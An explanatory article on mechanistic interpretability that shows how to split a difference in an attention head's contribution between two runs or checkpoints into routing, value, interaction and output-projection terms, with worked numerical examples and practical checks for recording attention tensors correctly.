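# Separating attention routing, value content and output projection to find where a behavioural difference arises

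## What an attention head computes, and where a difference can enter

An attention head carries information from some positions in a text to others. It is a component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, and they often start from a difference in behaviour. One model may answer two nearly identical prompts differently, or two checkpoints of a model (versions saved at different stages of training) may answer the same prompt differently. The researchers then look for the heads that contribute to the difference.

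Finding such a head does not show what changed in it. The head may attend to different tokens in the two cases. It may attend to the same tokens but take different content from them, or express that content differently. Or its output may be exactly the same, and later layers may process it differently. Correcting the behaviour requires knowing which of these happened, because the repairs differ. In what follows, a run means one forward pass of one model on one prompt, and every comparison is between two runs or two matched sets of runs.

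### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers, hundreds in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. From then on every position in the text has one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block (also MLP), which works on each position separately. Both compute something from the stream and add the result back to it. With normalisation left out, as in the survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, one layer amounts to

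$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

Each block only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the original embedding plus everything the blocks added. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to produce the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write this step for GPT-2 as $\text{LN}(x^{\text{final}})W_U$, where LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

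When a prompt has two candidate answers, $a$ and $b$, the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of $a$ minus the logit of $b$. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a positive value means the model favours $a$. Adding the same amount to both logits does not change the difference.

### One head in four stages

Let $X$ be the matrix of normalised residual-stream vectors that enter a layer, with one row $x_i$ per position. A head has three learned matrices that each project a row to a much shorter vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, often 64 or 128. They give the queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and value vectors $V = XW_V$.

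Queries and keys settle the routing:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right).$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score, the mask $M$ rules out later positions, and the softmax turns each row of scores into attention probabilities. $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to source token $j$. A head rarely puts all of its attention on one token. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), for example, a head that shows previous-token behaviour places only around 60% of its attention on the previous token. Because each row must sum to one, a head cannot attend more to one token without attending less to others.

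At the second stage the head gathers content. It takes the value vectors of the source tokens and averages them with the attention probabilities as weights:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \text{or for all positions at once} \quad z = AV.$$

This $z$ is the head output. It still has only $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, and the rest of the model never uses it in that form.

The third stage is the output projection, which maps $z$ back to the width of the residual stream. Standard descriptions of attention obscure the fact that each head has a projection of its own. In those descriptions the model lays the outputs of all $H$ heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by a single matrix $W_O$. But one can cut $W_O$ into $H$ blocks of $d_{\text{head}}$ rows each, and the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices in blocks then gives

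$$[z^{1}, z^{2}, \dots, z^{H}]\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1}\\ W_O^{2}\\ \vdots\\ W_O^{H}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z^{h}W_O^{h}.$$

The two sides are exactly equal. Each term $z^hW_O^h$ is the write of head $h$, the vector that this head alone adds to the residual stream. Some papers, including the Zhang survey, call the write the "head output". The heads can be separated only on the input side of the multiplication. Once the model has summed the writes, any channel of the result can contain contributions from every head. Huang (2026) shows in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* how code that doesn't account for this removes something other than a head.

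The write also divides by source token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, substitute the weighted sum into the projection and get

$$z_iW_O = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(v_jW_O).$$

A head's output is a sum of source contributions, each an attention probability times a projected value vector. A source with a large attention probability can still have little effect on the output if its projected vector is short or other contributions cancel it. In randomly chosen heads from Llama-3.1-8B, the first token of the text received a large part of the attention but contributed very little to the output.

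An experiment in training suggests that the value and the write should be treated separately. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) tried to train heads that a person could read directly, by constraining either the values, before the output projection, or the write, after it. Forcing the write to decode into vocabulary tokens made the values collapse to a constant that didn't depend on the input. Squeezing the values into the range from 0 to 1 and leaving the write free worked much better. Across five designs with 125 million parameters, 44–62% of value channels became selective detectors, and language quality was about level with an ordinary model. These are single-seed results at one size, so they may be evidence only about which constraints small models can be trained under.

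At the fourth stage the write acts on the rest of the model. Part of its effect is direct, because the write stays in the stream until the unembedding. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the columns of $W_U$ that belong to the two candidate answers. Their difference $u_a - u_b$ is the answer direction, and the dot product

$$(z_iW_O)\cdot(u_a - u_b)$$

estimates how far the write pushes the logit difference towards $a$. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used this calculation on prompts that contradict a known fact: "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. They computed the quantity for the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, an open model, with London and Warsaw as the two answers. One head, the seventh in layer 15, consistently pushed towards the memorised answer. When they multiplied its value vectors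 by a negative factor, the model gave the city in the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time. That is good evidence that the head matters. It does not tell whether the head mattered through where it attended or through what it carried, since a factor on every value vector is the same thing as a factor on the whole write.

The estimate has two limits. The final normalisation divides by a scale that depends on the entire stream, so the same write can change the logits more in one run than in another. The estimate also omits the write's indirect effect through later blocks. A later feed-forward block can transform the write, and a later head can use it in its queries, keys or values. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, named these three routes Q-, K- and V-composition. Multiplying the earlier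 head's weights by the later head's gives a single matrix for each route, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the products in full.

When heads compose through queries or keys, what one head writes affects where a later head attends. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that writes, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head's keys include this information, so without it the head would attend elsewhere even though its own weights were unchanged.

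### Query-key and output-value circuits

The distinction between where a head attends and what it moves comes from the same 2021 study. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices of a head always occur in pairs. The attention scores depend on queries and keys only through $W_{QK} = W_QW_K^\top$, and the write depends on values and projection only through $W_{OV} = W_VW_O$. (Papers that treat vectors as columns reverse the order of the factors.) For all positions together the write is

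$$AXW_{OV}.$$

The query-key (QK) circuit produces $A$, which multiplies from the left and mixes positions. The output-value (OV) circuit is the path through $W_{OV}$, which multiplies from the right and transforms the content of each position in the same way, regardless of which position receives it. $W_{OV}$ is a large square matrix, but its rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so a head can use only a small subspace of the residual stream.

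Some errors arise because a head's QK and OV circuits act separately. In a model with one layer and no feed-forward blocks, a head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", while the OV circuit makes "keep", once attended to, promote both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has no access to the word attending to "keep", the same head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights of trained models.

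"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" defends the separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In the paper's simplified models, which lack feed-forward blocks and normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV side does all the remaining computation.

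The argument also holds for most current models, which encode position by rotating queries and keys. This rotation changes $A$ but leaves $W_{OV}$ a single fixed matrix. *RoVE* (2026) explains this and then proposes a design that also rotates the values. In that design, what a head takes from a token depends on the token's distance, so the clean factorisation no longer holds.

The two circuits are separate operations, but both take the same stream $X$ as input. If something upstream changes the vector at one token, that token's key and value will usually both change, so the head's routing and content will both change from a single cause.

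The division between values and projection is also not unique. For any invertible $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ matrix $R$, replacing $W_V$ with $W_VR$ and $W_O$ with $R^{-1}W_O$ changes the head's value vectors but not its write. Value vectors from two checkpoints can therefore differ without affecting behaviour. It is often safer to treat values and projection together as the head's readout, as distinct from its routing.

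### Where a difference can enter

A difference enters at the routing stage when the head spreads its attention differently over corresponding tokens. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), for example, persuasive text changes which answer option's content a few late heads attend to. A difference enters at the value stage when the attended positions hold different content, so the same attention gathers a different vector. Two checkpoints with different $W_O$ blocks can turn the same head output into different writes at the output projection. An identical write can also have a different effect downstream if the later layers or the rest of the stream differ.

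When two prompts are compared in one model, the output projection cannot be where their difference arises, because both prompts use the same weights. If the head's writes differ, its outputs already differed before the projection. Only a comparison of checkpoints leaves all four possibilities open.

A head's final effect is not enough to determine whether a difference arose in its attention or its value vectors. In an example with invented numbers for the Poland prompt, a head attends only to "London" and "Poland", whose projected value vectors score +4 and −2 along the answer direction from Warsaw to London. With attention of 0.75 and 0.25, the head's write scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, in favour of London. In another run, the write scores −0.5. The attention may have changed to 0.25 and 0.75, which gives 1 − 1.5, or it may be unchanged while the projected value vector at "London" now scores 0,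 which gives 0 − 0.5. The logits are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires recording the intermediate stages or intervening on one of them.

Real models differ in this respect even on similar tasks. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) covers vision-language models that answer either from a picture or from prior knowledge. When the model answered from the picture, the share of attention on the image, averaged over the heads under study, was 0.22 higher in Qwen-VL 3B and 0.05 higher in PaliGemma 3B. An attention map would show most of what happens in the Qwen model's heads but very little in PaliGemma's, where the change has to come mainly from the representations.

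Researchers can also intervene on a single stage. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) forced selected heads, at the last position of the prompt, to place all their attention on one chosen token. It did not directly change the value vectors.

Activation patching, one of two interventions that recur throughout this field, replaces an internal quantity in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in the model's output. Variengien and Winsor call it an interchange intervention. The replaced quantity can be as large as a residual-stream vector or as small as one head's attention probabilities.

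To ablate a head, researchers replace its output with zero, an average value or a sampled value, and measure the change in behaviour. A large change means the behaviour depends on the head in that run. Ablation removes routing and content together, so it cannot by itself show which of them the behaviour depends on.

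## Choosing the two runs and recording each stage

The first decision is whether to compare one model on two prompts or two checkpoints on the same prompt.

### One model with two prompts

Both runs use the same weights, including $W_O$, so any difference in the activations must come from differences in the text. It therefore helps to change as little text as possible. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, the two versions of each question share the system message, the question, the answer choices in the same order and the closing instruction. The persuasive version argues for a wrong answer just before the choices, where the clean version has only the sentence "I don't have a preferred answer here."

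Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, controlled the text even more tightly. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, sequences of 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 As and a fixed cue for the answer. In one comparison, the first prompt had 50 Bs and then 150 Cs, and the second had 150 Bs and then 50 Cs. They measured the model's preference between two words, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. The logit difference between the words changed by 0.24. But changing the number of Bs also changes the symbols' positions. When Li and colleagues kept the counts equal and changed only the order, the logit difference changed by between 0.32 and 1.85 in four comparisons.

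Another option is to keep the context and change the question. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. One of their control prompts has the same record but asks what category it belongs to. Another asks what "IP" stands for. A head that matters equally for all these questions is probably not specific to retrieval.

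### Two checkpoints with one prompt

Two checkpoints can be run on identical tokens, but every weight may differ. A base model and its chat-tuned version may also need different prompt formats, which complicates the comparison. Training usually changes many things unrelated to the behaviour of interest, so a difference between the checkpoints is easy to find but hard to interpret.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose standards for this case. They define a behavioural shift with a metric $B$, such as the percentage of urgent medical questions on which a model recommends immediate care, and a threshold $\varepsilon_B$. A shift occurs when

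$$|B(M_{\text{post}}) - B(M_{\text{pre}})| > \varepsilon_B,$$

where $M_{\text{pre}}$ and $M_{\text{post}}$ are the checkpoints before and after the intervention. An explanation of the shift should then meet ten requirements as far as possible.

| Requirement | What the researcher has to do |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Use the same prompts, target answers, decoding settings and feature definitions for both checkpoints |
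| Localisation | Find the layers, heads or circuits where the change sits |
| Contrastive relevance | Give less weight to differences that also appear where behaviour stayed the same |
| Robustness | Repeat the analysis with paraphrased prompts and new training seeds |
| Specificity | Compare with a placebo, such as a checkpoint with similar training but without the suspected cause |
| Causal verifiability | Test the explanation with interventions, ideally in both directions between the checkpoints |
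| Operability | Find a way to reverse the shift with little other damage |
| Onset localisation | Find when in training the mechanism first appears |
| Traceability | Link each claim to the data, prompts and settings behind it |
| Clarity | Separate correlations from the results of interventions |

In their main example, Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on harmful medical advice. On 93 urgent prompts, the rate of urgent-care recommendations fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A placebo model fine-tuned the same way on correct advice showed no significant change. They then copied the original model's representation at the third-to-last layer into the fine-tuned model, which raised its rate to 22.6%. Copying in the other direction lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 percentage points.

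This is good evidence that the harmful change had taken effect by that layer. It doesn't identify a head or show whether the head's routing or values changed, because a residual-stream vector contains everything that earlier layers have added. The layer is also late, with only two after it. Ciaperoni and colleagues regard a patch at the last layer as trivial. In three larger models, their similarity measure gave the last layer, so they switched to another version of the measure. In two of the three, they still patched a different layer from the one that version gave.

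The placebo requirement seems the most useful of the ten, because without it one can easily attribute a change in behaviour to the wrong training. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, Ciaperoni and colleagues added "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt. The original model recommended urgent care more often with the added clause, while the harmful fine-tune barely responded. But a placebo fine-tuned on creative writing showed no significant response either, so the medical data may not have caused the loss of sensitivity. The confidence intervals are wide (2.2 to 17.2 points for the original model and −4.3 to 12.9 for the placebo), and the placebo may not have lost any sensitivity.

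### Lining up the runs

Each position in one run needs a counterpart in the other. This is automatic when two checkpoints receive the same tokens, and easy when two prompts have the same length. Otherwise, one should match positions by their role in the prompt, since the same token in an answer option may have a different index in each run. For some measurements, *How LLMs Are Persuaded* adds up the attention on each answer option, from its letter to the line break after it. The persuasive passage has no counterpart in the clean prompt, but attention to it leaves less for the options, so the total attention on such unmatched text is worth recording too.

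In longer answers, the runs have different inputs as soon as they generate different tokens, and later differences may only be consequences of that. Feeding both runs the same answer prefix, up to the point where they choose differently, solves this. If one run answers "The capital is London" and the other "The capital is Warsaw", both should receive "The capital is" and be compared at "is". *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose between numbers, also compares runs at a token they share. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* avoids the problem because the model has to answer with a single letter.

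Most studies analyse the last position of the input, because its logits predict the answer. This misses heads that act at earlier positions, such as those that write information at an option token for a later head to read. Kadir and colleagues therefore removed heads at every position, although they recorded head outputs only at the last one.

The behavioural measure should be graded, because a yes-or-no measure of whether the answer flipped hides smaller changes. A logit difference shows these changes, provided that each answer is a single token, which Li and colleagues checked for theirs. Probabilities are also graded, but they have floor and ceiling effects. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, patching one head raised the correct answer's probability by about 12 percentage points in both Llama and Gemma, but it raised the answer's logit by 1.3 in Llama and 4.2 in Gemma.

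Near-ties also cause trouble. The persuasion researchers found that when two options were almost level, small numerical differences between graphics processors could change the selected answer. They kept only examples where the chosen option led the others by at least 0.10 in probability in both runs. This made the patching results more stable but limited them to clear-cut cases.

### What to save for each head

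Four quantities are needed for each head:

- the attention probabilities, after the softmax;
- the value vectors at all source tokens;
- the head output $z$, which is the head's part of the input to the output projection;
- the write, $zW_O^h$.

Kadir and colleagues record the head outputs by intercepting the input to $W_O$, where each head has its own slice of the vector. They warn against assuming that a slice has $d_{\text{model}}/H$ numbers, because some models set the head dimension independently. Code that assumes this may cut the vector in the wrong places and mix two heads.

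The attention probabilities are often harder to record. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documentation, basic attention builds the full attention matrix in memory. Faster implementations avoid this by rearranging the calculation. FlashAttention, for example, works in small blocks. These implementations compute the same head output but may never hold a complete matrix to save. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a library for recording and editing model internals, therefore uses the slower basic version when a user wants the probabilities.

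Changing the implementation can introduce errors. SemanticDiff's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* records a masking bug in Hugging Face's code that arose when a user requested Llama's attention probabilities. Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo models had copies of the same masking logic. If a mask lets a head attend to later tokens, each row of probabilities still sums to one, so one also has to check that the entries for those tokens are zero.

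Updates to the library can cause similar problems. From version 4.54, Qwen and Llama layers returned a plain tensor instead of a tuple, so code that used to take the first item of the tuple would now take the first prompt in the batch. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

### Shared values, biases and rounding

The previous section gave every head its own keys and values. Many recent models use grouped-query attention instead, in which several query heads share one set. In the notation of *PeekKV* (2026), $g(h)$ is the group that contains head $h$, and the head's output and write are

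$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, v_j^{g(h)}, \qquad \text{write}_i^h = z_i^h W_O^h.$$

Each query head still has its own attention probabilities and its own block of $W_O$. Two heads in a group can therefore produce different outputs from the same values, as *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out.

*Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) gives the example of a layer in which 16 query heads share 4 value heads. Replacing everything that reads from one value head replaces four head outputs, or 512 numbers. Similarly, editing a shared value vector changes the input to four heads, so the experimenter can't attribute the result to any one of them. To edit the vector for one head alone, the code has to give that head a separate copy.

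Biases need separate treatment as well. If the value projection has a bias $b_V$, the head output is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}(x_jW_V + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_jW_V + b_V,$$

because the probabilities sum to one. The bias adds the same vector wherever the head attends, and it cancels when one subtracts two runs of the same model. An output-projection bias $b_O$ is different, because the layer adds it only once, after summing the writes. It belongs to no head, and dividing it among them would be arbitrary. It also cancels between two prompts, but two checkpoints may have different output biases, and then that difference needs its own entry.

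Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 also normalise the attention block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which divides every head's write in a layer by the same scale. A head's contribution can therefore shrink when another head's write grows, even if its own write is unchanged.

Rounding can also distort the comparison. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* mostly used BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. In this format a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125, so a logit difference of a few tenths may be only two or three steps. Li and colleagues ran some experiments in BF16 and others in 32-bit precision, and didn't pool the results.

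### Rebuilding the model's own results

Most of these mistakes produce plausible numbers. The best protection is to recompute the model's results from the saved tensors, stage by stage:

1. Compute the attention scores from the queries and keys, apply the mask and softmax, and compare the result with the model's probabilities.
2. Multiply the probabilities by the values of the right group, and compare the result with the input to the output projection.
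3. Multiply each head output by its block of $W_O$, add up the writes and any output bias, and compare the sum with the attention block's output before any normalisation.

An error at the first stage suggests a problem with the mask, the scaling or the position encoding. If the error first appears at the second stage, the values probably come from the wrong group. If it first appears at the third, the likely causes are a wrongly cut slice or a missing bias.

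*How LLMs Are Persuaded* checked its reconstruction of attention before an experiment on position encoding. The researchers rebuilt the queries and keys of selected heads from the recorded inputs, computed the softmax in float64 (about 16 significant digits), and compared the results with the model's own scores and probabilities. They then removed the rotation that encodes position, and the heads still gave most attention to the same answer option in at least 94% of prompts. Without the check, a difference between attention with and without the rotation could have come from a faulty reconstruction.

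A reconstruction can be computed with high precision and still be wrong. *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026) reports two kinds of error for all 14 heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the projection biases included. Two algebraically equivalent ways of computing the combined write, both in float64 throughout, had a mean squared difference of about $10^{-29}$. The mean squared difference from the model's own 32-bit write was much larger, at $7 \times 10^{-14}$, and the largest difference in any single number was $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$. The first comparison confirms the algebra, but its error could be just as small if both calculations used the wrong tensors, so only the second shows how closely the reconstruction matches what the model computed. How much error is acceptable also depends on the size of the effect, since a mismatch of 0.01 in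 the logit difference matters little for an effect of 3 but a great deal for one of 0.02.

Code that edits activations also needs a test. Restoring all the relevant attention outputs at once should bring back most of the original behaviour. The design partly guarantees this recovery, so *When Every Choice Is Correct* treats it as a check on the implementation. It then tested single heads, whose results the design does not guarantee, including the 128-number slice of one head in layer 33.

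## Splitting the difference into a routing part and a value part

Once the saved tensors reproduce the model's own results, algebra can split a head's difference between two runs into a part from attention and a part from values. The split is exact for both the head output and the write, but it does not show what later layers do with the write. Testing that requires an intervention.

### The formula and an example

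Let $A_1$ and $V_1$ be the attention probabilities and value vectors in run 1, and $A_2$ and $V_2$ those in run 2. With $\Delta A = A_2 - A_1$ and $\Delta V = V_2 - V_1$, the head output in run 2 is

$$A_2V_2 = (A_1 + \Delta A)(V_1 + \Delta V).$$

Multiplying this out and subtracting $A_1V_1$ leaves three terms:

$$\Delta(AV) = \underbrace{(\Delta A)V_1}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{A_1(\Delta V)}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{(\Delta A)(\Delta V)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

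The routing term is how much the output would change from run 1 if the head used the attention of run 2 with the values of run 1. The value term is how much it would change if the head kept the attention of run 1 but used the values of run 2. The interaction is the rest of the total change, and it is zero unless both the attention and the values differ between runs.

A token that exists only in run 2, such as one in an added passage, has no value vector in run 1, so its whole source contribution should have its own entry.

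Differences between vectors are easier to interpret when projected onto the answer direction, $u_a-u_b$. Let $s_j = (v_jW_O)\cdot(u_a-u_b)$ be the score of source token $j$, and let $a_j$ be the attention it receives from the position under study. The head's total score is then $\sum_j a_js_j$, and a difference in this score splits into the same three terms.

Suppose a head attends to only two tokens. In run 1, its attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the tokens' scores are 2 and −1. In run 2, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the scores are −0.5 and −1.

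| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.60 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.20 | 1.40 |
| Run 2 | 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35 | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.30 | −0.65 |
| Routing term | −0.1 × 2 = −0.20 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Value term | 0.8 × (−2.5) = −2.00 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | −2.00 |
| Interaction | −0.1 × (−2.5) = 0.25 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | +0.25 |

The three terms add up to −2.05, the difference between the two runs. Nearly all of it comes from the changed value at token 1. The head pushed towards answer $a$ in run 1 and towards $b$ in run 2, yet the two attention rows have a cosine similarity of 0.987. Anyone who compared only the attention maps would probably conclude that the head did the same thing both times.

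Attention probabilities sum to one, so their changes sum to zero. Adding a constant to every score therefore alters the routing entries for single tokens but not their total, and shifting attention between tokens with equal scores has no effect on the total. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, subtract the head's original output from every value vector before multiplying by the changes in attention probability. In the example, subtracting 1.4 from both scores leaves 0.6 and −2.4, so the routing entries become −0.06 for token 1 and −0.24 for token 2. The total is still −0.30, but most of it now belongs to token 2, which makes more sense because the head moved attention to a token that scored far below the head's average.

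### The interaction and the order of the changes

Token 1's score is 2.5 lower in run 2, but the head also gives that token 0.1 less attention, so the lower score reduces the output by 0.25 less than it would have if attention had stayed the same. This 0.25 depends on both changes, and there is no correct way to assign it to one or the other.

The problem becomes clearer if one changes the factors one at a time. Two sets of attention probabilities and two sets of values allow four combinations:

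| | Values of run 1 | Values of run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of run 1 | 1.40 | −0.60 |
| Attention of run 2 | 1.10 | −0.65 |

If the routing changes first, the score goes from 1.40 to 1.10 and then to −0.65, so routing accounts for −0.30 and the values for −1.75. If the values change first, the score goes from 1.40 to −0.60 and then to −0.65, so the values account for −2.00 and routing for −0.05. Both calculations are correct, but the routing share is six times larger when the routing changes first.

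A formula with only two terms has to include the interaction in one or both of them. The main theorem of Huang and colleagues multiplies the value changes by the new attention probabilities, so its value effect includes the interaction. In the example, it would give −0.30 and −1.75.

The three-term formula avoids this choice but still depends on which run is the starting point. If it is run 2, the routing, value and interaction terms are +0.05, +1.75 and +0.25, which are not the earlier numbers with their signs reversed.

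The symmetric version removes the dependence on direction by giving half of the interaction to each factor. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, write it with the averages of the two runs, $\bar A = \tfrac12(A_1+A_2)$ and $\bar V = \tfrac12(V_1+V_2)$:

$$\Delta(AV) = (\Delta A)\bar V + \bar A(\Delta V).$$

In the example, the average scores are 0.75 and −1, and the average attention is (0.75, 0.25). Routing therefore accounts for −0.1 × 0.75 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.175, and the values account for 0.75 × (−2.5) = −1.875. Averaging the results from the two orders gives the same numbers. For two factors, this split equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

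Liang and colleagues use this rule as one step of a larger method. They mask some of the tokens in a prompt, measure how the log-probability of a fixed response changes, and trace the change back through every operation of the model to the masked tokens. On Qwen3-8B, their method did better than six others on 10 of 13 tasks, by a measure based on deleting the tokens it ranked highest. This result tests the whole method and is only weak evidence for dividing the interaction equally rather than another way, so the equal division is best regarded as a convention.

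A careful report would give all three terms, or the symmetric pair and the size of the interaction. In the example, the interaction (0.25) is almost as large as the routing term (−0.30), so routing's exact share depends on the convention. The values matter more in either order, because their contribution is at least 1.75 in magnitude and that of routing is at most 0.30.

### How large the interaction can be

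Huang and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out the interaction. In two small Qwen2.5 models, they replaced the keys and values of a span of tokens with those from another prompt. They calculated the resulting change in one layer's attention write and used the gradient from the original run to predict how the margin between two answers would change. Then they ran the edited model to check the prediction.

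In layer 21 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a retrieval task, adding the separate effects of the keys and the values gave an average error of 0.108 in the margin. Including the interaction reduced the error to 0.008. Across six combinations of model, layer and task, the reduction was between 89.3% and 99.6%. The edits left the query unchanged, but two natural prompts usually have different queries too, so the figures may not carry over exactly. They are still good evidence that the interaction can be too large to ignore.

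The interaction term matters much less for small changes. Scaling an edit by a factor $\alpha$ shrinks the routing and value terms roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, but shrinks the leading part of the interaction in proportion to $\alpha^2$. An edit at a tenth of the strength therefore has about a hundredth of the interaction. The routing and value terms may be enough to compare two prompts that differ in one unimportant word, but comparing two prompts that lead to opposite answers probably requires the interaction term as well.

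For infinitesimal changes the interaction disappears, and the remaining terms can say more about where the routing effect comes from. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives how the write at position $r$ responds to a tiny change $\delta$ in the vector $x_m$ at position $m$. With vectors as rows, and the scaling of the attention scores absorbed into $W_{QK}$, the response is the sum of three terms:

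- value: $A_{rm}\,\delta W_{OV}$;
- key: $A_{rm}\,(x_rW_{QK}\delta^\top)\,(x_m-\mu_r)W_{OV}$;
- query, only when $m=r$: $\delta W_{QK}\Sigma_rW_{OV}$.

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the token vectors, weighted by the attention from position $r$. The value term passes the change directly to the head's output. The key term moves attention towards or away from token $m$, which affects the output only to the extent that the token differs from $\mu_r$. The query term applies when the changed position is $r$ itself.

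A single change can appear in both the value term and the key term. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, researchers injected a concept vector at one token and asked the model which token they had changed. The injection altered both keys and values, and for concepts that the model located more accurately, these changes aligned better with the computations of certain middle-layer heads. Even an exact split therefore shows only how a difference passes through a head, and repairing the head would leave an earlier cause in place.

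### Two checkpoints

When the runs come from two checkpoints, the output projection can change too. The values also need a further division, because $V = XW_V$ can change through the inputs $X$ that earlier layers supply or through the head's own weights:

$$\Delta V = (\Delta X)W_V^{1} + X_1(\Delta W_V) + (\Delta X)(\Delta W_V).$$

If the head has a value bias, the difference in the bias belongs with the changed weights.

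The write is now a product of four factors that may all differ. A full expansion would have fifteen terms, eleven of them interactions, and few readers would want to see them all. Changing one factor at a time gives a shorter formula that is still exact:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta(AXW_VW_O) ={}& (\Delta A)X_1W_V^{1}W_O^{1} + A_2(\Delta X)W_V^{1}W_O^{1} \\
&+ A_2X_2(\Delta W_V)W_O^{1} + A_2X_2W_V^{2}(\Delta W_O).
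\end{aligned}
$$

These four terms give the effects of changing the attention, the inputs, the value weights and the output projection, in that order. The four changes can be made in 24 orders, and each order assigns the interactions to the terms differently. Averaging over all 24 gives the counterpart of the symmetric version. This takes little compute for one head, because it requires only the sixteen products that combine old and new factors. However, most of these products mix parts of the two models, so neither model computes them.

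If most of the difference comes from $\Delta X$, training has probably changed something upstream, and this head only passes the change on. If it comes from $\Delta W_V$ or $\Delta W_O$, training has changed the head itself. $\Delta A$ can be divided between inputs and weights in the same way, by recomputing the attention from the new inputs with the old query and key weights. The recomputation is necessary because the softmax isn't a product of its inputs, so $\Delta A$ can't be expanded into separate terms as a product can.

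Training may also have changed the unembedding matrix, and with it the answer direction. The simplest solution is to use one checkpoint's direction for both writes and report the effect of the changed direction separately. Otherwise, a difference that arose after the head would appear as a difference in what the head wrote.

### What the split cannot identify

The terms for $\Delta W_V$ and $\Delta W_O$ can be large even when nothing important has changed, because an invertible matrix can move between $W_V$ and $W_O$ without changing the head's output. Suppose a head has one value channel. In checkpoint 1, a token has a value of 3 and the output projection multiplies it by 2 along the answer direction. In checkpoint 2, the value is 6 and the projection multiplies it by 1. The score is 6 in both checkpoints, but the split gives +6 for the values and −6 for the output projection.

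Keeping the two matrices together as $W_{OV}$ solves this. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses such a combination, a matrix $T$ with one projected value vector per token. The difference in $T$ between checkpoints can then be split into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to the changed $W_{OV}$. A separate $\Delta W_O$ term is easy to interpret only in special cases, such as when fine-tuning left $W_V$ frozen.

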